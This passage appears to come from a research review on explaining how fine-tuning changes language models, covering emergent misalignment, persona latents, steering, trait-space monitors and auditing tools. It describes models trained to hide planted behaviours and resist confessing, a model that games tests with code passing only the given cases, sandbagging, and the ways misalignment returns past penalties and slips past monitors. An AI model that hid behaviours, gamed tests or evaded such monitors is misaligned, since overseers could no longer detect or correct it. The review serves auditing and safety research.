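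$K^+$ contains the latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. If a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned one, it adds 0.25 to the sum. If its activation in the fine-tuned model is 0.8, it adds nothing, because the penalty applies only to movement in the harmful direction. The average is over the tokens of the training answers.

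The fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to give bad financial advice, so a successful intervention keeps that behaviour and leaves the model well behaved elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers to general prompts misaligned, compared with 0% in the original model. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, the rate was 21%, and the model gave bad financial advice about as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. With $\lambda$ at 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Much of this incoherence seems to come from later layers adapting to the constraint. With every layer after the penalised one frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its usual level.

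Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other training data, including bad legal advice and code with vulnerabilities. At one value of $\lambda$, the penalty removed an average of 93% of the misalignment across six domains, while incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The whole procedure also greatly reduced misalignment when repeated on a smaller Llama and on Qwen 2.5 7B.

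A model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly malicious, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same or a lower training loss.

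Penalising random latents had no such effect, so this is good evidence that the rises and falls of the chosen latents normally help produce the misalignment. But the evidence is about the 20 latents as a group, and doesn't show that any one of them was necessary.

### The misalignment comes back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations.

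One possible explanation for the misalignment returning is that the latents had changed their meaning, so the penalty no longer acted on what it was meant to. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a latent can take on a new role without the reconstruction getting worse. Another is that layers after the penalty had learned to produce misalignment by themselves, but the misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.

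The evidence best supports the remaining explanation, that the model found other directions at or before the same layer. The misalignment disappeared when that layer's activations were replaced with the original model's as each new token was generated. Another search of the relapsed model found new latents that could steer it, and penalising these along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower during long training.

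The behaviour can therefore appear without the original latents. The easiest way for training to produce it seems to involve them, and blocking them delays the behaviour until training produces it another way. A developer who monitored only those latents could miss the relapse.

*Preventative steering* is meant to remove the training pressure instead. Researchers add a direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to build it into the weights, and stop adding it afterwards. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned to hallucinate or flatter users. Fine-tuning alone gave trait scores of 89% to 100%. With the strongest steering, hallucination scores were still 70% to 95%, and sycophancy scores 28% to 76%. The models evidently learned much of each trait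 in other ways.

The side effects were sometimes larger than the intended effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering to reduce hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score fell only to 77.3%. Each result comes from a single run. Even so, researchers who measured only harmful requests would have credited the hallucination direction with a large effect that had little to do with hallucination.

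### Where the persona latents come from

If fine-tuning amplifies characters that a model already represents, the model's pre-training text should contain those characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* looked for such text in one million web documents, split evenly across 24 topics. It used these documents as a substitute because the pre-training data of its four models isn't public. For each of 23 latents that could steer a model into misalignment, the paper ranked the documents by the latent's average activation.

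Many of the top documents describe villains, often on fan sites. Others are about coercion and control, including first-hand accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who present violence as self-defence. The sarcasm latents respond to mocking text on many subjects. These documents show what activates the latents, but not that the models learned the latents from them.

The team then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 unedited documents that most activated one of its latents. The targeted latent rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight its rise was among the 200 largest. But the models tended to write in the style of web text and showed no clear misalignment, so raising a persona latent is not enough to make an assistant malicious.

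For a fairer test, the team picked three latents, selected documents that activate them, and had a language model write a user prompt to match each document. One version of the resulting dataset keeps the human text as the answer, with web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o mini uses the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. These are the rates of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate:

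| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents as answers | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Model-written pairs based on those documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Model-written pairs based on random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

The paper concludes that human-written documents do not reliably induce emergent misalignment, while model-written pairs on the same content do. The last row shows that content matters as well as form.

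The contrast is less clear than it looks, because only coherent answers can count as misaligned. After training on the human-written documents, 73% of Gemma 2's answers were incoherent, so the 2.29% of all answers that were misaligned make up about 8.6% of the coherent ones. The figure for the model-written pairs is 7.5%, so the human-written documents no longer show a lower rate for Gemma 2. For Gemma 3, the rates are 6.7% with the human-written documents and 11.5% with the model-written pairs. At a lower learning rate and with 500 documents, both models stayed mostly coherent and were misaligned less than 1% of the time. This result better supports the paper's conclusion, though such light training may have taught the models little.

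Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers from a question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each chemistry question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers may have done harm through a separate effect that OpenAI's team suspected, in which unfamiliar phrasing makes a model's answers garbled and provocative. In support, Wang and colleagues found that having GPT-4o lightly rewrite human-written data reduced both incoherence and misalignment. But phrasing doesn't easily explain why the downvoted answers did more harm.

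The format of the training data probably matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Training on advice caused significantly more misalignment than training on the same content written as code, and the paper puts the average drop from the change of format at 52.5%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* suggests that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. That would explain why stories about villains have little effect, since the villain is a character other than the assistant, whereas harmful answers to a user present the assistant itself as the villain.

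### A collapse of the characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. In its experiment, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models played 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, rating every statement ten times. The experiment compared the original models with copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code.

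If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average rating by character $p$ on question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation over the ten repeats, the two main measures are

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \left(\frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}\right)^{-1}$$

$S$ measures how much the characters differ from one another, and $R$ measures how consistent each character is. After training on insecure code, $S$ rose by 70% on average and $R$ fell by 75%. Answers also moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code.

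*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* attributes the rise in $S$, which might seem the opposite of a collapse, to the characters losing nuance, because all-or-nothing answers push their averages further apart. Most of the loss of consistency isn't specific to harmful data, since fine-tuning on secure code reduced $R$ by 60%. The ICML 2026 abstract includes DeepSeek-V3.1, but the revised paper leaves it out because both fine-tuned copies answered most open-ended questions with code. That reason is sensible, but the omission removes a model in which secure and insecure code reduced $R$ almost equally.

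The paper also examined activations in Qwen3-235B for 1,000 characters. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the participation ratio estimates how many directions the characters effectively use:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 4 when four directions have equal variance, and about 1.06 when one holds 97% of the variance and the others hold 1% each. Moving every character by the same vector doesn't change the ratio, so a uniform shift towards villainy could not lower it. In the final layer, training on insecure code reduced the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point, and the comparison used one training run for each kind of code.

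Both accounts could be partly right. These observations would help separate them:

| Test | Favours an amplified persona | Favours a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Have the misaligned model play harmless characters | They stay as distinct and consistent as after harmless training | They become cruder and less consistent |
| Ask the misaligned model the same questions repeatedly | One recognisable character keeps appearing | The character changes from answer to answer |
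| Save copies of the model during training | The persona latents rise before the characters deteriorate | The characters deteriorate first |
| Penalise changes to the original model's role-play during harmful training | Misalignment still appears | Misalignment mostly disappears |

On the first test, the questionnaire results support a collapse, as does a comparison with toxic role-play. When the original models played villains, they gave low ratings for care and fairness, whereas the models trained on insecure code kept those ratings high and raised others. But a collapse alone doesn't obviously predict two other results. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o is enough to make it malicious, and penalising 20 latents prevents most misalignment. The paper suggests, however, that the toxic persona latent might itself reflect a failure to keep characters coherent. The last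 test in the table, which the paper proposes as future work, would be the most decisive.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that both kinds of explanation leave out the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, it measured how far each prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were merely told to be evil showed almost no such pattern on average (−0.08), which the paper takes as evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. But that average combines very different results, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's correlation is about the same after harmful fine-tuning.

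Fine-tuning could also amplify a persona more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. Measuring the persona latents on the same prompts would test this. If both the latents' rise and the misbehaviour shrink as prompts become less like the training data, the two explanations are compatible. If the latents rise equally on all the prompts while the misbehaviour fades, something else must determine when the model misbehaves.

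## Do explanations built from latents beat simpler methods?

Explaining a change through latents takes a dictionary, descriptions, control models and many hours of steering. A researcher could instead give both models the same prompts and ask a language model how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* first sets out what a good explanation should do, then compares this approach with an SAE-based one.

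### Scoring an explanation

A hypothesis about fine-tuning, such as that the fine-tuned model gives riskier advice than the original, should hold on prompts that weren't used to find it and correctly identify which model shows the behaviour more. It should also be worth knowing and, ideally, surprising. Some hypotheses are too narrow to matter much, such as "uses more vertical bars", or too vague to act on, such as "gives better answers".

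To check a hypothesis, the researchers show a judge model a new prompt with both answers. The judge picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither, without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose that over $n$ prompts it picks the expected model $n_+$ times and the other model $n_-$ times. The frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are then

$$f = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{acc} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

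If the judge picks the fine-tuned model on 45 of 500 prompts, the original on 5 and neither on 450, the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 90%. Earlier work used a single score, $(n_+ - n_-)/n$ in this notation, which is 0.08 here. A hypothesis that applies to all 500 prompts but is right on only 270 also scores (270 − 230)/500 = 0.08, although its accuracy of 54% is barely better than guessing. Measuring frequency and accuracy separately lets a researcher look for rare but reliable differences, which are usually what a safety audit needs to find.

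Three language models also rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are subjective, so they are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute scores.

High accuracy shows that a description fits new answers from the same collection of prompts, but the description may not help anyone predict how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Accuracy also doesn't reflect differences that a method missed.

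### Reading the two models' answers

Both methods start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the language-model method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis. The SAE method runs both sets of answers through a separate Llama model and compares how often each latent fires. Gemini then turns the largest differences into hypotheses.

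Those latents describe the two models' outputs, not their internal activations, so the comparison tests latents as a way to summarise text but doesn't test ranking them by activation difference inside a fine-tuned model.

These are some of the hypotheses for a Qwen 2.5 7B model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice:

| Method | What the fine-tuned model does more | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
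|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Language model | Makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often as a simple, overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |

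Both methods found the harmful advice. The SAE's hypothesis, which also covers overconfidence, applied five times as often and scored higher for interest, so it is arguably the best in the table. The hypothesis about connecting words mixes an important observation with a trivial one.

Only the language-model method detected that fine-tuning had cut the average answer from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. There may be no single latent for answer length, and a longer answer gives almost every latent more chances to fire, so the change was probably spread over many latents. Missing it is less serious in practice because a word count would also have detected it. However, differences in length can also distort comparisons of how often latents fire.

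The two methods were about equally accurate across three pairs of models. Both averaged above 87% for the Qwen model and for a fine-tuned Gemma. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the SAE method was somewhat more accurate (72.3% against 63.4%). The language-model method gave more abstract hypotheses for every pair, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. For example, the newer Gemini used more tables, and the language-model hypothesis was about tables that organise information, while the SAE hypothesis was about vertical bars and hyphens.

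Neither method found that the Gemma model had learned to assume the user is a woman. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers from either model assumed a female user. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts also showed no significant difference between the models. The text contained so little evidence of the assumption that a better summary would not have helped. The researchers think the model's activations might have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

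### Reading the inside without a dictionary

A researcher with access to both models' activations still doesn't need an SAE. Minder and colleagues found that an AI agent could identify the subject of narrow training using the average difference between the two models' activations, though mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the signal.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get a clearer signal from something simpler, the scores that each model gives to every possible next token. They run both models on ordinary web text. At each position $x$, they find the 100 tokens $v$ whose scores fine-tuning raised most, and then count how often each token makes the list:

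$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{orig}}(x), \qquad s(v) = \#\{x : v \text{ is among the 100 largest } \Delta^v(x)\}$$

Taking 30 positions from each of 1,000 texts gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a given token would appear in about 23 of them by chance, so one that appears in thousands stands out. The method found more relevant tokens than the average activation difference at every mixture the team tried, including two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. An agent based on GPT-5 also identified the training subject better with these tokens.

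The team then tried a harder case, a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The results included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and another was "Kotlin", a programming language. For Spanish and multilingual text, the results included words for colours, which fit a belief about answers in Spanish.

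The team had the list of 52 when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor without that list could reasonably follow up "chocolate" by asking the model for recipes, but "math" and "Tech" would suggest very little. Like the trace in Minder and colleagues' models, these tokens indicate a subject, but the auditor still has to find out what the model does with it.

### Directions chosen in advance

If a developer already knows what to worry about, it is possible to measure that directly. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each one, the researchers give the original model system prompts that express the trait and others that contradict it. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length one, is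 the trait's direction $d_t$. At each saved copy $k$ of a model in training, they measure how far the average activation $\bar h$ has moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

A regression then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The researchers fitted it for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four fine-tuning datasets, and tested it on three others. They counted a copy as dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 test copies.

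| What the regression used | Dangerous copies missed | Safe copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven main directions of change in the activations | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The SAE did only slightly better than seven directions for unrelated properties, such as humour and formality, which missed 36.9%. But this SAE was weak. The researchers trained it in seconds on a small sample, and its 256 latents are far fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in an activation. Averaging the activations before encoding them may have weakened it further. The result shows that seven well-chosen directions work very well, but it gives little evidence about how a full-sized SAE with known persona latents would do.

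The monitor detects more than the fact that training has moved the model. The researchers trained some copies on reckless answers to questions about extreme sports and others on sensible answers to the same questions. The sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far in trait space as the reckless ones did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. Even so, over all four models, the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous copies and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

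The monitor doesn't explain why a model changed, and it needs examples of the problem in advance. It missed 68% of dangerous copies when the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data were left out of the fitting stage. A monitor fitted on LoRA training missed more than a fifth of the dangerous copies from full fine-tuning. The monitor also gives little early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it first raised the alarm at the same saved copy where misalignment crossed the threshold, and in four it did so later.

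### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, skip both latents and directions and train the model to answer in words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts by making thousands of fine-tuned models $M_i$ whose change $y_i$ is known. The team then trains one adapter $A$, a small set of extra weights, so that any of these models with the adapter added gives the right answer to a fixed question $q$:

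$$\min_A \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_i \mid q\big)$$

In the main test, each model had a hidden topic that it brought up only when a message began with a secret code. Given its code, one model turned every answer into a comparison with basketball. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A judge scored how closely each answer matched the real topic, from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76 without the code. OpenAI's o4-mini, which guessed the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, averaged 1.38. When the same questions began with the code, o4-mini averaged 4.73, about as well as the adapter did without it.

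The advantage is much smaller when a model's training is obvious from its output. For models trained on variations of one news story, the adapter's one-sentence summaries scored 4.22, compared with 3.65 when the model wrote a story and o4-mini summarised it.

The method also generalises poorly. The adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking the model without any adapter (1.21). Adapters trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right in any of the five models the team tried. On fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter's score fell to 2.75. Making examples as varied as the changes an auditor might meet is a bigger obstacle than cost, since an adapter that has only learned to name topics can't be expected to report a toxic persona. The computing for all 4,760 Qwen3-4B models cost under $80, or about 1.6 cents each.

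### Do SAE tools help an auditor?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an AI agent different tools and counting how often it found a planted behaviour. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

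With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model.

The SAE did help in one case. In models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific laws. But it found the scepticism in 15 runs with the text-completion tool and in 14 with an activation oracle, which describes activations in words.

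The agent sometimes missed the behaviour even when it had the right latent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool returned a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. A stronger agent might have connected the latent to the behaviour.

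The SAE tool also differed from the method that most studies of fine-tuning use. It filtered out latents about syntax and listed those most active in the fine-tuned model on 50 general prompts, without comparing them with the original Llama. Many of them were presumably just as active before fine-tuning. The result is therefore evidence against reading one model's latents, but much weaker evidence against ranking latents by how much they rose.

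In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of human auditors tried to work out which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The auditors skipped SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later tried public SAEs on two of the models that they already knew were sandbagging, and remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. They too mostly looked at one model at a time.

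### When latents are worth the effort

A language model that reads both models' answers is the better choice for a first account of how those answers differ. It is about as accurate as the SAE method, needs no dictionary, and produces hypotheses closer to what people want to know. Token scores or an average activation difference are usually enough to identify the subject of a narrow fine-tune. An SAE can still help with small, regular details, such as a change in notation, that a summary would leave out.

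A frozen dictionary may also have no latent for what changed, and the alternative, a Delta-Crosscoder, must be trained for every pair of models. Trait directions avoid the problem of missing latents because a researcher can build one for any property a prompt can describe.

The case for latents is stronger when nobody knows which property to describe. Trait directions measure only the traits that researchers list in advance, and an adapter can answer only the kinds of question it was trained on. Ranking latents doesn't require such a list. Wang and colleagues didn't set out to look for sarcasm, and OpenAI's researchers are unlikely to have chosen a latent for political argument as a cause of both malice and excessive agreement. Researchers lose this advantage if they keep only the latents whose descriptions sound relevant.

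A latent also comes with a direction that a researcher can add to or subtract from a model's activations to test whether it causes a behaviour. A written hypothesis about the model's answers takes more work to test because it has no such direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used these directions to limit misalignment during training. But simpler methods also produce directions. In AxBench, a difference of averages steered better than SAE latents, and by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had switched to directions built from contrasting prompts for its suppression tests. Latents seem most useful for finding out what to build a direction for, and a simpler method can then build it.

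The evidence for that advantage comes from separate case studies, because none of these comparisons tests an auditor given the latents that rose most against one given a summary of the models' answers. AuditBench could support such a test, since the original Llama and an SAE for it are public. One group of agents would get the 100 largest activation differences with descriptions, and another would get a language model's summary of how the answers differ. The scoring would also need to change. Allowing ten guesses without penalising wrong ones rewards a method that produces many plausible ideas, so the test should also include models fine-tuned on harmless data.
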